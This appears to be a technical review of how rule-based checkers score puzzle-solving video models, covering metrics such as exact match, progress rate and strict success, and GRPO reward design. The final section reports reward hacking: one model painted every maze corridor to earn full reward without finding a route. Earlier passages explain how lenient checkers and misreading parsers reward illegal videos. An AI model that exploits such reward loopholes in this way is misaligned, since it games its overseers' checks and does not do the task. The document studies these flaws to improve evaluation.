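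Zhang and colleagues also use a solver to find the first unsolvable state in a failed Sokoban video. They call a move *safe* if it is legal and leaves the puzzle solvable. They examined 149 points where a failed attempt and a successful one diverged after the same history. At 63.8 per cent of these points, the failed attempt's next move was safe, and the attempt often lost the puzzle one to four steps later. A dead-state test would often flag a step after the one where the attempts diverged. The earlier move may have led the model towards the mistake, or the model may have made an unrelated mistake afterwards, and the comparison doesn't show which.

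### Detours and undone moves

A measure of progress can also penalise moves that the solution requires. In the Sokoban solution above, the player has to walk down and right to get beneath the box. Neither move shifts the box, so a measure based only on the distance between the box and its target would show no progress.

The same problem can occur with a single agent. Consider another FrozenLake board:

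```
G  .  .
H  H  .
E  .  .
```

The elf is two cells below the gift, but a hole blocks the direct way. The only safe route goes right along the bottom row, up the last column and back along the top, which takes six moves. Suppose a checker estimates progress by adding the row and column differences between the elf and the gift. This estimate starts at 2, rises to 3 after the first correct move and reaches 4 after the second, so the checker would call both moves non-optimal. Breadth-first search gives 6, 5 and 4 for the same positions, because it counts moves along routes the elf can take. Xu and colleagues report that their model learned to make such detours around obstacles after reinforcement learning, while the version trained only by imitation got stuck.

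Breadth-first search needs the right state as well as the right rules. In Keys-and-Doors, a player may have to walk away from the door to fetch a key, which looks like a step backwards on a map that records only distances to the door. With three keys, there are eight combinations of collected and uncollected keys, and each needs its own map. MiniBehavior needs one map for an agent that still has to fetch the printer and another for an agent carrying it. Xu and colleagues describe a progress map that covers every position, but they don't explain how it treats these two stages.

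For the Sliding Puzzle, Jun and colleagues instead check, whenever the tiles come to rest, whether the only optimal next move is to undo the previous one. If it is, their checker treats the previous move as a mistake and goes back to the board before it. No legal move in this puzzle creates a dead state, since the solver can always slide a tile back, but a bad move still wastes the rest of a limited-length video.

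This test is more lenient than requiring progress at every step, as the 3×3 FrozenLake board shows. When the elf is at (3,2), moving left or right raises its distance to the gift from 1 to 2. Moving right takes it back to (3,3), where the only optimal move is to return to (3,2), so the undo test would flag the mistake. Moving left takes it to (3,1), where it can return to (3,2) or go up to (2,1), both one move from the gift. Because undoing the step isn't the only optimal move, the test would let the step pass, even though the step adds two moves to the route.

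If the solver is exact, the test never flags a move that brought the puzzle closer to its solution, because undoing such a move can't be optimal. However, it misses some wasteful moves. Adding the test to the Sliding Puzzle checker raised the share of puzzles solved by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, again in a search that restarts failed videos.

A program can't store the distance for every arrangement of a large Sliding Puzzle as it can for FrozenLake. A 5×5 puzzle, the largest that Jun and colleagues use, has about 7.8 × 10²⁴ arrangements that legal moves can reach. The program therefore has to search from the current board each time, which is practical only if the solution is short or the search is well guided.

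### FlowFree and the missing distance

In FlowFree, the obvious measure of progress is the number of empty cells, since the solver has to fill the board. But every newly painted cell reduces that number by one, whether or not it belongs to a solution. This board has two red dots and two blue ones:

```
R  .  .
.  .  R
B  .  B
```

Suppose the red path starts at (1,1) and has reached (1,2). Four cells are still empty. The path can continue right to (1,3), and from there it joins the other red dot. The blue path can then fill the remaining cells:

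```
R  R  R
B  B  R
B  B  B
```

The red path could also turn down from (1,2) to (2,2). Like the correct move, this one is legal and leaves three empty cells, so it gets the same score. But it makes the puzzle unsolvable, because nothing can now fill (1,3). A path through that corner would have to connect (1,2) with the red dot at (2,3), and the red path has already left (1,2) in another direction.

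Counting the joined pairs of dots doesn't solve the problem. The red path could run from (1,1) through (2,1) and (2,2) to the dot at (2,3), while the blue path runs along the bottom. Both pairs would be joined without crossing, but (1,2) and (1,3) would remain empty and no path could reach them.

Zhu and colleagues use a weighted sum of four measures instead:

| What the measure covers | Weight |
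|---|---|
| Valid paths from one dot to its partner | 0.15 |
| Preservation of the original dots | 0.35 |
| Connected regions of each colour | 0.30 |
| Coverage of the board by valid path colours | 0.20 |

This sum measures how many features of a solved board the picture has, not how many moves are left. For example, if the model drew nothing, every original dot would still be there, so the board would get the full 0.35 for preservation without being any closer to a solution.

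If the solver can't erase or repaint cells, an exact program could give a more faithful answer. The number of moves left is the number of empty cells if the puzzle can still be solved, and infinite otherwise. Determining whether it can still be solved is difficult because it requires solving the rest of the puzzle.

Legality in FlowFree also depends on how the researchers want the solution drawn. Zhang and colleagues require one continuous walk across the board. Each new cell must extend the current path or, once that colour is complete, start a new colour at a dot next to the last painted cell. Paint may never disappear or change colour. In the solution above, the red path ends at (2,3), so the blue path has to start at the neighbouring dot, (3,3). Starting it at (3,1) could produce the same finished board, but the checker would reject the video. That rejection is correct under the instructions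 Zhang and colleagues give their model, though it would be a false reject if only the finished puzzle mattered.

### Legal, useful, optimal and well drawn

A *legal* step follows the rules. A *useful* step is legal and also reduces the number of moves left. An *optimal* step is part of a shortest solution from the starting board. Xu and colleagues use "optimal" more loosely, for any legal step that reduces the number of moves left from the agent's current position.

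The difference appears after a detour. Suppose the elf on the first board goes from (3,3) to (3,2), left to (3,1), up to (2,1) and right to the gift. The last two steps each reduce the distance by one, so both belong to Xu and colleagues' optimal class. But the elf has taken four moves when two were enough, and neither of those steps is on a shortest route from the start. Under a metric that requires a perfect trajectory, such as Xu and colleagues' exact match, this run fails even though the elf reaches the gift legally. Zhang and colleagues also count redundant moves as failures in five of their six VBVR-MultiStep tasks, because the instructions for those tasks specify the shortest solution.

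Whether the image is *well drawn* is a separate matter again. The table compares five steps on the first board:

| Step | Well drawn | Legal | Useful | Optimal from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) to (3,2), elf drawn cleanly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (3,3) to (3,2), elf smudged but recognisable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (3,3) straight to the gift | Yes | No | No | No |
| (3,2) to (3,1) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
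| (3,1) to (2,1), after that detour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A checker that returns only "pass" or "fail" has to merge these columns, and how it merges them affects which skills it rewards. Zhang and colleagues keep some of them apart in RoboTwin-Plan, a set of tasks in which a simulated two-armed robot rearranges blocks on a table. They sort each failed video by its first error, which can be a broken rule, an unfinished plan or a visual defect in the arm or the blocks. After they trained the model further on corrections of its own mistakes, the share of videos that failed because of a broken rule fell from 7.7 to 4.9 per cent, and the share with unfinished plans fell from 7.7 to 4.1 per cent. Visual defects rose from 10.7 to 13.0 per cent. Overall success rose from 73.9 to 78.0 per cent, so the decline in drawing quality would not have been visible from that figure alone.

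On new block layouts and longer plans, rule violations stayed at 38.0 per cent after the same training, while visual defects rose from 20.7 to 32.0 per cent and success fell from 26.7 to 21.3 per cent. Without separate counts of violations and defects, a reader could easily have mistaken the drop in success for a decline in rule-following.

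## Checkers as evaluation metrics

Researchers combine a checker's verdicts into a single score for a test set in several ways, and two reasonable metrics can rank the same models in opposite orders, even with the same videos and parser.

### Five definitions of success

This FrozenLake board has two shortest solutions, each four moves long:

```
.  .  G
.  H  .
E  .  .
```

The elf starts at (3,1) and the gift is at (1,3). The elf can reach it by going up the left side and along the top, or along the bottom and up the right side. Suppose the reference solution contains only the second route, and a model draws three pictures, with the elf at (2,1), then at (1,1), then on the gift. The first two steps are legal, but the third jumps over (1,2).

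The oldest kind of score measures overlap with the reference. *Precision* is the share of the model's output that appears in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference that the model reproduced. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the score counts the cells that the elf enters, the model's three cells and the reference's four share only the gift's cell, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 0.29. Zhu and colleagues count changed pixels in Maze, cells in FlowFree and moves in Sokoban. A Sokoban move has to match the reference move at the same position, so one extra move at the start can stop all later moves from matching.

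Xu and colleagues compare a run with every shortest solution and keep the best result. For a puzzle whose shortest solutions have n steps, they define two metrics, in which a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise:

```
exact match    =  max over routes m of   Π(j=1..n) [step j matches route m]
progress rate  =  max over routes m of   (1/n) Σ(j=1..n) Π(k=1..j) [step k matches route m]
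```

Two steps match if the same action produces both. *Exact match* is therefore 1 only when the whole run follows one of the shortest solutions. The *progress rate* is the fraction of a shortest solution that the run completes before it first deviates. In the example, the first two steps match the left-hand route and the third matches no action, so exact match is 0 and the progress rate is 2/4.

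The run meets the standard for end-state success because the last picture shows the elf on the gift, but it fails the strict standard because of the jump. Zhang and colleagues report the strict success rate, which is the percentage of test puzzles that a model solves under the strict standard, using the fewest possible moves when the instructions ask for that.

The table also includes two legal runs. One follows the left-hand route perfectly. The other steps right to (3,2), steps back, and then takes the left-hand route, using six moves in all.

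| Metric | Jump to the gift | Left-hand route | Wasted step, then left-hand route |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 against the reference | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Exact match | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Progress rate | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| End-state success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strict success | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strict success with fewest moves | 0 | 1 | 0 |

F1 scores the perfect solution lowest of the three because the researcher stored the other route. The progress rate puts the illegal run above the legal detour because it counts nothing after the first departure. Exact match gives both 0. It agrees with the last row because a legal run that reaches the gift in the fewest possible moves is, by definition, a shortest solution.

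Reference matching and rule-based success also diverge on real models. On FlowFree, a model that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs reached an F1 of 42.8 per cent and solved 2.5 per cent of the puzzles. Google's Veo 3.1, which they did not fine-tune, reached an F1 of only 7.5 per cent but solved 4.0 per cent. The difference in solved puzzles could be due to chance, but the fine-tuned model solved no more puzzles despite its 35-point lead in F1, probably because one wrong cell makes a solution fail even when many others are the right colour.

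One F1 figure in the same results is almost certainly a mistake. For Sokoban after reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues report a precision of 34.0, a recall of 12.5 and an F1 of 29.4. F1 can't exceed the ordinary average of precision and recall, which is about 23 here, even if one computes F1 for each puzzle and then averages. Calculating F1 from the reported precision and recall gives 18.3, barely above the model's 17.6 before reinforcement learning. The success rate is safer to use for that game.

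### Exact match in *Visual Planning*

Xu and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 FrozenLake boards and 1,000 Maze boards, with 250 of each size from 3×3 to 6×6 for each game. They also used 403 MiniBehavior boards, of which 204 were 7×7 and 199 were 8×8. They kept the test layouts out of the training data, although a MiniBehavior layout can appear more than once with the agent in a different starting cell.

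They compared their image model after fine-tuning on correct solutions with the same model after reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned a text model of similar size, Qwen 2.5-VL-Instruct, to look at the first picture and write the list of moves. The table gives exact match followed by progress rate, in per cent:

| Model | FrozenLake | Maze | MiniBehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model, fine-tuned | 75.4 / 79.5 | 59.0 / 64.0 | 33.8 / 52.2 |
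| Image model, reinforcement learning | 91.6 / 93.2 | 74.5 / 77.6 | 75.8 / 83.8 |
| Text model, fine-tuned | 68.6 / 84.4 | 60.9 / 70.3 | 31.3 / 56.1 |

The image model with reinforcement learning scores highest throughout. The ranking of the two fine-tuned models depends on the metric. On FrozenLake and MiniBehavior, the fine-tuned image model has the higher exact match, but the fine-tuned text model has the higher progress rate.

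Every run with an exact match also has a progress rate of 1, so the difference between the two columns comes entirely from the failed runs. On FrozenLake, the text model's failed runs followed a shortest route for half its length on average, (84.4 − 68.6)/(100 − 68.6), while the image model's failed runs followed one for only a sixth. A text model can't make the elf vanish or appear twice, which rules out some early failures. It also can't lose points because a parser misreads a good drawing.

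Exact match treats a broken rule and a detour alike, so the share of failures that contain an invalid action adds useful detail. Reinforcement learning cut that share from 73.7 to 25.1 per cent on Maze, from 60.6 to 36.9 per cent on FrozenLake and from 78.3 to 29.6 per cent on MiniBehavior. The total number of failures fell as well, so it is more informative to convert these figures into percentages of all test boards:

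| Task | Failed with an invalid action: fine-tuned → reinforcement learning | Failed with legal moves only: fine-tuned → reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 14.9 → 3.1 | 9.7 → 5.3 |
| Maze | 30.2 → 6.4 | 10.8 → 19.1 |
| MiniBehavior | 51.8 → 7.2 | 14.4 → 17.0 |

On Maze, runs that failed with an invalid action became almost five times less common, while failures with only legal actions nearly doubled. Many of the model's remaining mistakes are detours.

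Some of those detours may still reach the goal, in which case strict success would be higher than exact match. Xu and colleagues don't report strict success, but their table gives its limits. On Maze, the fine-tuned model's strict success is between 59.0 per cent, if no legal failure reached the goal, and 69.8 per cent, if all of them did. For the model with reinforcement learning, the limits are 74.5 and 93.6 per cent. The two models' ranges don't overlap on any of the three tasks, so the model with reinforcement learning would also score higher on strict success.

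The reinforcement-learning model's lead over the fine-tuned model depends much more on board size. On FrozenLake, its exact match falls from 97.6 per cent on 3×3 boards to 82.4 per cent on 6×6 boards, the largest in training. On 250 boards of size 7×7, it drops to 20.4 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for the fine-tuned model. On 7×7 mazes, the two models score 10.0 and 9.2 per cent, a difference of two boards. On 9×9 MiniBehavior boards, the reinforcement-learning model solves one board in 250 and the fine-tuned model solves none.

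The model's score fell by about 8 points from 5×5 to 6×6 boards and by 62 from 6×6 to 7×7, so the unfamiliar size is a more likely cause than the longer routes. Exact match doesn't distinguish worse planning from worse drawing. The model uses 256 tokens per picture, or about seven per cell on a 6×6 board and five on a 7×7 board. On the familiar sizes, drawing errors that build up from picture to picture seem to matter little, since exact match on FrozenLake rose only from 91.6 to 92.1 per cent when Xu and colleagues gave the model true pictures as input in place of its own.

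### A solved board at the end of an illegal video

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice between end-state and strict success matters. They fine-tuned the same video model, Wan2.2-5B, to solve Sokoban in three ways. One version generates all the frames of a video jointly. Another generates 32 frames at a time, each block conditioned on the earlier ones. The third, which they call frame-wise, generates four frames at a time, the length of a single move in their videos. They then scored each version's videos by both standards:

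| How the model generates the video | End-state success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
| All frames jointly | 98.2% | 50.8% |
| 32 frames at a time | 84.5% | 75.0% |
| Frame-wise | 83.5% | 83.0% |

The choice of metric reverses the ranking. Joint generation is nearly perfect when only the last frame is checked, but ranks last when every transition is checked. The gap between its two scores is 47.4 points, which means that on a test set of 1,000 puzzles, 474 videos end on a solved board after breaking a rule. In these videos, boxes vanish or reappear, the player is duplicated, and objects teleport. Frame-wise generation produces about five such videos.

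The version that follows the rules best finishes the fewest puzzles. This is probably because a model that obeys the rules can get stuck in a dead state, while one that breaks them can still draw the box on its target.

End-state success is particularly weak evidence in Sokoban because the first image shows where the boxes have to go, so a model can draw the solved board without working out a single push. Similarly, in FrozenLake it only has to draw the elf on the gift. The last frame is much stronger evidence in FlowFree, where the finished board contains all the paths and is itself the solution, and in Zhu and colleagues' Maze videos, which end with the whole route drawn. However, it can't show whether a wall disappeared halfway through the video and came back.

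Requiring the fewest moves has a smaller effect. On the six VBVR-MultiStep tasks, it lowers the score for frame-wise generation from 85.7 to 74.8 per cent and for joint generation from 24.3 to 22.3 per cent. The three versions rank in the same order, and most of the effect comes from Tower of Hanoi.

### The dispute over Zhu and colleagues' test

Zhang and colleagues took their Sokoban puzzles from Zhu and colleagues but rejected the original scoring. They say it tolerates invalid Sokoban transitions for up to half of a video and judges Maze and FlowFree on the final frame only.

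Zhu and colleagues describe their tests differently, at least for Sokoban. They say the test evaluates "process validity" over all frames, checks that the player and boxes move according to the rules, and compares the final state with the target. They mention no tolerance for invalid transitions, so a reader would take this as strict success. For Maze, they require a connected path between the markers that doesn't pass through walls. For FlowFree, they check the endpoints, the connections between cells of each colour, and how much of the board the model has filled. All of these can be checked from the last frame, so the objection about those two games is plausible, but they don't say which frames the tests use.

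The evaluation code would show whether Zhang and colleagues' objection about Sokoban is correct. DarthZhu's *VideoRLVR* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists the two trained models, the training and evaluation data, and the paper, but no separate evaluation program, so the objection rests on Zhang and colleagues' account. That account is easier to believe because the Sokoban reward that Zhu and colleagues use in training includes the fraction of transitions that are valid. If their success test reused that fraction and passed anything above one half, it would behave as Zhang and colleagues say. This is a guess about the code, and neither group describes the test in those terms.

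Zhu and colleagues report very low success rates on Sokoban, at 2.9 per cent after five epochs of fine-tuning and 6.1 per cent after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues' jointly generated videos, which come from the same base model, reach 50.8 per cent on a test that is supposed to be harder. A lenient test would have inflated Zhu and colleagues' rates, so something else must explain the difference.

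Zhang and colleagues redrew the puzzles, spread each move over four frames where Zhu and colleagues had used one, trained a separate model for each game, and changed the training schedule. For FlowFree they also replaced 123 of the test puzzles, partly because they found no 8×8 boards in the original test set. The two groups' success rates are therefore not comparable, even for games with the same name. The models and data are public, so running both tests on the same set of generated videos would directly measure the difference in leniency between them.

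### Models that never saw the benchmark's drawings

A parser is written for a particular drawing style and number of frames per move. A model fine-tuned on the benchmark's videos has learned both, but a general video model hasn't, so it may turn the player to face the other way, restyle a crate, or make two moves where the parser should find one. The checker can then reject a correct solution because the parser can't read the video.

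Zhang and colleagues had this problem with ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, Veo 3.1 and three open models. They gave each model the first frame and the same prompt as their own model, resized the output and ran the usual checkers. Then they reviewed the videos by hand, relaxed the rules and accepted videos with minor errors. They also dropped the requirement for the fewest moves, because nobody had trained these models to find the shortest solutions.

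Even so, the models solved few of the tasks. Seedance 2.5 solved none of 20 FlowFree puzzles, one of 20 Sokoban puzzles, six of 30 VBVR-MultiStep puzzles and two of 30 robot tasks. Veo 3.1 solved one Sokoban puzzle and nothing else. The plain Wan2.2-5B model solved nothing on any of the four benchmarks.

The relaxed rules favour the untrained models, so they can't explain why those models' results fall so far below Zhang and colleagues' own. But they do mean that the results table compares models held to different standards. Zhang and colleagues don't define a minor error, which makes the review hard to repeat. The samples are also small, at 20 puzzles each. A model that could solve one puzzle in ten would fail all 20 in about 12 per cent of such tests.

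Clip length is another limitation. Veo 3.1 always generates eight-second clips. At the pace of Zhang and colleagues' training videos, that is enough for 32 Sokoban moves, but their longest test puzzle needs 51.

Zhu and colleagues also tested six general video models, and all of them scored 0 on Sokoban. They don't mention reviewing the videos by hand. General models may not keep to their pace of one move per change of frame, so the checker could have rejected some correct solutions. But Zhang and colleagues found one success in 20 for Veo 3.1, which suggests that a careful review wouldn't have added many.

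A model that answers in text doesn't have to draw the grid, so the checker can replay its moves without parsing an image. Zhang and colleagues gave 50 random puzzles from each of four test sets to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It solved all the ordinary and hard FlowFree puzzles, all the ordinary Sokoban puzzles and 96 per cent of the hard Sokoban puzzles. Their best video model solved between 66 and 90 per cent.

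Earlier, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 Pro solved 66.0 per cent of their mazes and their own video model 72.2 per cent, and they suggested that language models face a bottleneck when representing a maze as tokens. The games differ, but the result for Claude Opus 5.5 makes a general bottleneck less likely. All these scores count solved puzzles, but a video fails if one frame is wrong, while a text model can make mistakes in its reasoning and still write down the right moves.

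### Partial credit and questions to a judge

Other benchmarks give credit for less than a full solution. Zhang and colleagues say that VBVR, a large suite of video-reasoning tasks, awards partial credit using pixel heuristics, and that its VBVR-MultiStep collection has no automatic evaluation. Zhu and colleagues report that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on VBVR averages 61.0 on the suite's out-of-domain tasks. Under Zhang and colleagues' relaxed rules, the same model solves 11.3 per cent of VBVR-MultiStep. The tasks differ, so scoring can't explain the whole gap, but the 61.0 shouldn't be read as the percentage of puzzles solved.

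The model from VBVR-Pro, a successor suite with checkable rewards, solves 7.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say its training method gives each video a single reward, so the reward doesn't identify which step went wrong.

In the VBVR-MultiStep test set, 45 per cent of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles also occur in the training data if one ignores the colours. A model could solve those from memory, and even the strictest checker would count them as successes. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a new test set of 100 puzzles per task with layouts that never occur in training.

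*Reasoning via Video* (2025), which introduces the VR-Bench benchmark, comes closer to Xu and colleagues' approach. The benchmark covers Sokoban, 3D mazes and three kinds of flat maze, and reports exact match, success rate and a progress measure called the precision rate. The precision rate has the same formula as Xu and colleagues' progress rate, except that it uses one optimal path instead of taking the best match over all optimal paths. The two rates agree when a puzzle has only one shortest solution. On the FrozenLake board above, a perfect run along the left-hand route would score 0 if the benchmark had stored the other route.

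The same model can score very differently on different measures. On mazes with traps, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an exact match of 13.9 per cent and a precision rate of 57.6 per cent, so its failed attempts followed the optimal path for about half its length on average. The video model Kling v1 has a success rate of 27.8 per cent on 3D mazes but an exact match of 0, so none of its successes followed the optimal path. Those successes could be legal detours or videos that broke a rule on the way, and these two numbers aren't enough to tell which.

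*MMGR* (2025) evaluates its maze videos with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of coded rules. The model receives the generated video, a picture of the correct solution and a list of questions. It checks whether the green square reaches the red square and stops there, whether the green square touches or crosses a wall in any frame, and whether the maze itself changes. Another question asks whether the square backtracks or tries several paths. Each video also gets a binary overall score for success or failure.

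A learned judge like this needs no template of the player and no fixed number of frames per move, so it suits models that draw in their own style. The question about the maze also covers erased walls, which a checker with stored walls can miss. However, the benchmark's scores depend on how well Gemini 2.5 Pro can spot one bad frame in a video.

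## Checkers as reinforcement-learning rewards

A checker's misreadings can do more harm when it serves as a reward than when it serves as a metric, where each one makes a single test result wrong. Every reading used as a reward changes the model, so an illegal step that the checker scores as good can become more common. GRPO also needs the attempts in a group to receive different scores, because it learns only from the differences between them.

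### One reward per step

Xu and colleagues reward each new picture according to the class of the step it shows:

```
optimal step                  +1
valid but non-optimal step     0
invalid step                  −5
```

A picture that the parser can't read counts as invalid and also gets a reward of −5. Xu and colleagues think this penalty encourages the model to keep the board's structure intact, because a picture with the elf missing gets the same penalty as one where the elf moves through a wall.

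The large penalty favours caution. Suppose the model can either draw a safe detour, which earns 0, or attempt a useful step that it sometimes draws illegally. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its average reward is p − 5(1 − p), so the detour earns more when p is below 5/6. This may explain why reinforcement learning on Maze reduced illegal failures but increased failures with only legal moves. Xu and colleagues report no runs with a smaller penalty, so the explanation is untested.

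### Random walks before rewards

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to continue random walks across the board. For each input, the researchers choose one of the legal next boards at random as the target, so the model learns what legal steps look like but not which ones are useful. This stage uses 170,621 input-target pairs for FrozenLake. The second stage applies GRPO to 12,806 inputs from shortest solutions, the same inputs that the purely fine-tuned model learns from.

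After the first stage, the model's exact match is only 11.1 per cent on FrozenLake and 0.5 per cent on MiniBehavior, so nearly all of its planning ability comes from the second stage. The random walks don't improve imitation either. When Xu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on shortest solutions after the random walks, exact match on 6×6 FrozenLake boards was 33.2 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for a model that skipped the walks.

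The walks help because they leave the model with varied behaviour. A model that has only imitated shortest solutions tends to draw the same next step every time. If it draws that step with probability 0.99, all ten pictures in a group show it about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰). The pictures then earn equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. If a model instead chooses evenly among four legal moves, two of which are useful, all ten pictures earn the same reward in only about 0.2 per cent of groups.

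Xu and colleagues measured this variety as entropy, which is zero when a model always makes the same choice. The fine-tuned model's entropy fell almost to zero during training. Its earlier versions were more varied but drew more invalid steps. The model trained on random walks came close to the entropy of a planner that moves at random, with fewer invalid steps. These measurements support the explanation, but Xu and colleagues don't report running GRPO from the fine-tuned model, which would test it directly.

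### A group of ten pictures

GRPO turns each reward into an *advantage*, which shows how the candidate compares with the rest of its group. In its standard form, the advantage of candidate k is

```
A(k) = (r(k) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)
```

Suppose the model generates ten next boards, of which four are optimal, three are valid but non-optimal and three are invalid. The rewards add up to 4 − 15 = −11, so the mean is −1.1. The standard deviation is about 2.59. An optimal board therefore gets a normalized reward of (1 + 1.1)/2.59, or about +0.81.

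Now suppose the parser misreads one of the invalid pictures as optimal. The mean rises to −0.5 and the standard deviation falls to about 2.29:

| Picture | Advantage if all readings are correct | Advantage after the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | +0.81 | +0.65 |
| Valid but non-optimal | +0.43 | +0.22 |
| Invalid, read correctly | −1.51 | −1.96 |
| Invalid, misread as optimal | | +0.65 |

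The training objective then uses the ratio ρ, which is the probability that the updated model gives a picture divided by the probability that the old model gave it. Each candidate contributes

```
min( ρ·A,  clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )
```

where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. When A is positive, the objective grows as the picture becomes more likely, until ρ reaches 1 + ε. When A is negative, it grows as the picture becomes less likely, until ρ reaches 1 − ε. The limits stop a single group from changing the model too much.

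The misread picture should have had an advantage of −1.51, but training now reinforces it as strongly as a truly optimal one. The opposite error does similar damage. If the parser reads one of the four optimal pictures as invalid, that picture's advantage drops from +0.81 to −1.21.

Occasional false accepts matter less than consistent ones. If the parser misreads a certain kind of illegal picture as optimal with probability q, the picture's average reward is −5 + 6q, which exceeds the reward for a harmless detour only if q is above 5/6. But a drawing that the parser always misreads as optimal gets +1 every time, and training can make it common.

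The correct readings also show that the reward pushes the model towards legal steps first and useful ones later. In this group, a wasteful but legal step has a positive advantage because the invalid pictures pull the mean reward below that step's reward. Once the model stops drawing invalid pictures, a group might have seven optimal candidates with an advantage of +0.65 and three non-optimal ones with −1.53.

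### The printed formula

The advantage formula in Xu and colleagues' paper appears to subtract the group's maximum reward, where standard GRPO subtracts the mean, so no picture could have a positive advantage. In the group above, with correct readings, optimal pictures would get an advantage of 0, non-optimal ones −0.39 and invalid ones −2.32.

A model might still learn from such values, because making bad pictures less likely makes other pictures more likely. But the formula wouldn't direct the freed probability towards the optimal pictures in the group, and some of it could go to illegal pictures that the model hadn't yet generated.

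The formula is probably a misprint. Xu and colleagues describe their method as GRPO and say they trained with TRL, a public library for reinforcement learning. If they used its standard GRPO trainer, they subtracted the mean. Zhu and colleagues also refer to the group mean when they explain how GRPO calculates advantages. Anyone reproducing the method should check the released code before copying the equation.

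### The same reward for a written plan

Xu and colleagues also tried their reward on Qwen 2.5-VL-Instruct, which writes out a list of moves, and averaged the rewards over those moves. With averaging alone, a model could write one correct move on a board that needs four, stop, and earn +1, the highest possible score. They therefore counted every missing move as invalid, which lowers that plan's score to (1 − 15)/4 = −3.5.

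With this reward, the model reached 54.4 per cent exact match on FrozenLake, compared with 68.6 per cent for the same model fine-tuned on correct plans. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward was too coarse, because a plan with two useful moves followed by two wasteful ones scores the same as a plan with the wasteful moves first. Rewarding the progress rate, which counts only the correct moves before the first mistake, raised exact match to 60.1 per cent. They attribute the remaining gap to the model misreading the board before it plans.

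The comparison with the image model isn't entirely fair. The paper doesn't describe a random-walk stage for the text model. The text model also gets one reward for a whole plan, whereas the image model gets a separate reward for each step.

### One reward for a whole video

Zhu and colleagues give each video a single reward after the model has generated it in full. Their diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in 20 steps during this training. Normally, the starting noise determines the whole result, so the intermediate steps have no probabilities for GRPO to adjust. Zhu and colleagues therefore add noise during these steps, which makes each one a draw from a Gaussian distribution with a probability they can calculate.

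They add this noise and train only during the first ten steps, when the video's overall layout takes shape. On Maze, this shortened each training update from 156 to 93.5 seconds and left the success rate almost unchanged, at 72.2 per cent compared with 72.3.

The reward depends on the game. For FlowFree, it is the weighted sum of valid paths, preserved dots, connected colours and board coverage described earlier. The other two are:

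```
Maze       R = connectivity × wall respect

Sokoban    R = 0.5 × boxes on targets
             + 0.5 × share of valid transitions
```

Maze multiplies the scores for connectivity and wall respect, so a video needs to do well on both to score highly. A video that draws nothing crosses no walls, so it could score 0 for connectivity and 1 for wall respect. Averaging those scores would give 0.5, but multiplying them gives 0.

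The Sokoban reward adds its two parts, so a single broken rule lowers it only slightly. Suppose a video shows 20 transitions in a two-box puzzle, a box teleports onto its target in one of them, and both boxes end in place. If the first part of the reward is the share of boxes on targets, this video scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 19/20 = 0.975. A video that obeys every rule but places only one box scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. If both videos were in the same group, GRPO would favour the one with the teleport. A legal solution would score 1, but the model has to generate one before GRPO can favour it.

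### Gains and partial credit

Zhu and colleagues started from a model that they had fine-tuned for five epochs, or passes through the training data, and then ran one epoch of reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same model for another five epochs. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test puzzles per game:

| Training | Maze | FlowFree | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 66.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
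| Fine-tuning, 10 epochs | 69.0% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Fine-tuning, 5 epochs, then reinforcement learning | 72.2% | 7.9% | 6.1% |

The evidence is clearest on FlowFree, where the number of solved puzzles rose from 24 to 79, while extra fine-tuning added only one. On Maze, extra fine-tuning achieved nearly half of the gain, and the remaining 3.2 points are small enough that they could be due to chance. The Sokoban result depends on the disputed success test. If that test accepts invalid transitions, some of the added successes may be videos with teleports, which the reward barely penalises.

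One epoch of reinforcement learning also takes far more computation than one epoch of fine-tuning, because the model generates 16 videos for each puzzle. The table therefore doesn't compare the two methods with equal computation.

To find out whether partial credit was necessary, Zhu and colleagues also trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else:

| Training updates | Maze | FlowFree |
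|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 67.2% | 2.3% |
| 400 | 68.9% | 2.5% |
| 600 | 70.1% | 2.4% |
| 800 | 71.5% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 72.9% | 2.5% |

On Maze, the all-or-nothing reward worked as well as the product of connectivity and wall respect. On FlowFree, it had no visible effect. Zhu and colleagues explain that the model succeeds so rarely on FlowFree that most groups contain only failures, which all earn 0. They say the same about Sokoban but report no figures for it.

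Rare success is probably only part of the reason. If every FlowFree puzzle had a 2.4 per cent chance of success, about 32 per cent of groups of 16 would contain at least one success, and the model could learn from those. More likely, the model often solves a few easy boards and never solves most of the others. Measuring the success rate on each training puzzle would test this.

### Filling every corridor

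Zhu and colleagues found reward hacking in Maze when they removed the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. Early in training, the model stopped drawing a route and earned the highest possible reward by painting every corridor and leaving the walls intact.

A small maze shows why. S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall:

```
S  .  #  .  .
#  .  #  .  #
.  .  .  .  G
```

The correct route covers seven cells, including the start and the goal. Painting all 11 open cells also connects S to G without touching a wall, so both parts of the reward are 1. The reward checks whether the paint connects the two markers, but it doesn't limit the amount of paint or require a single line. Since all the open cells in Zhu and colleagues' mazes are connected, a model can get full reward on every maze by painting all of them, without finding a route.

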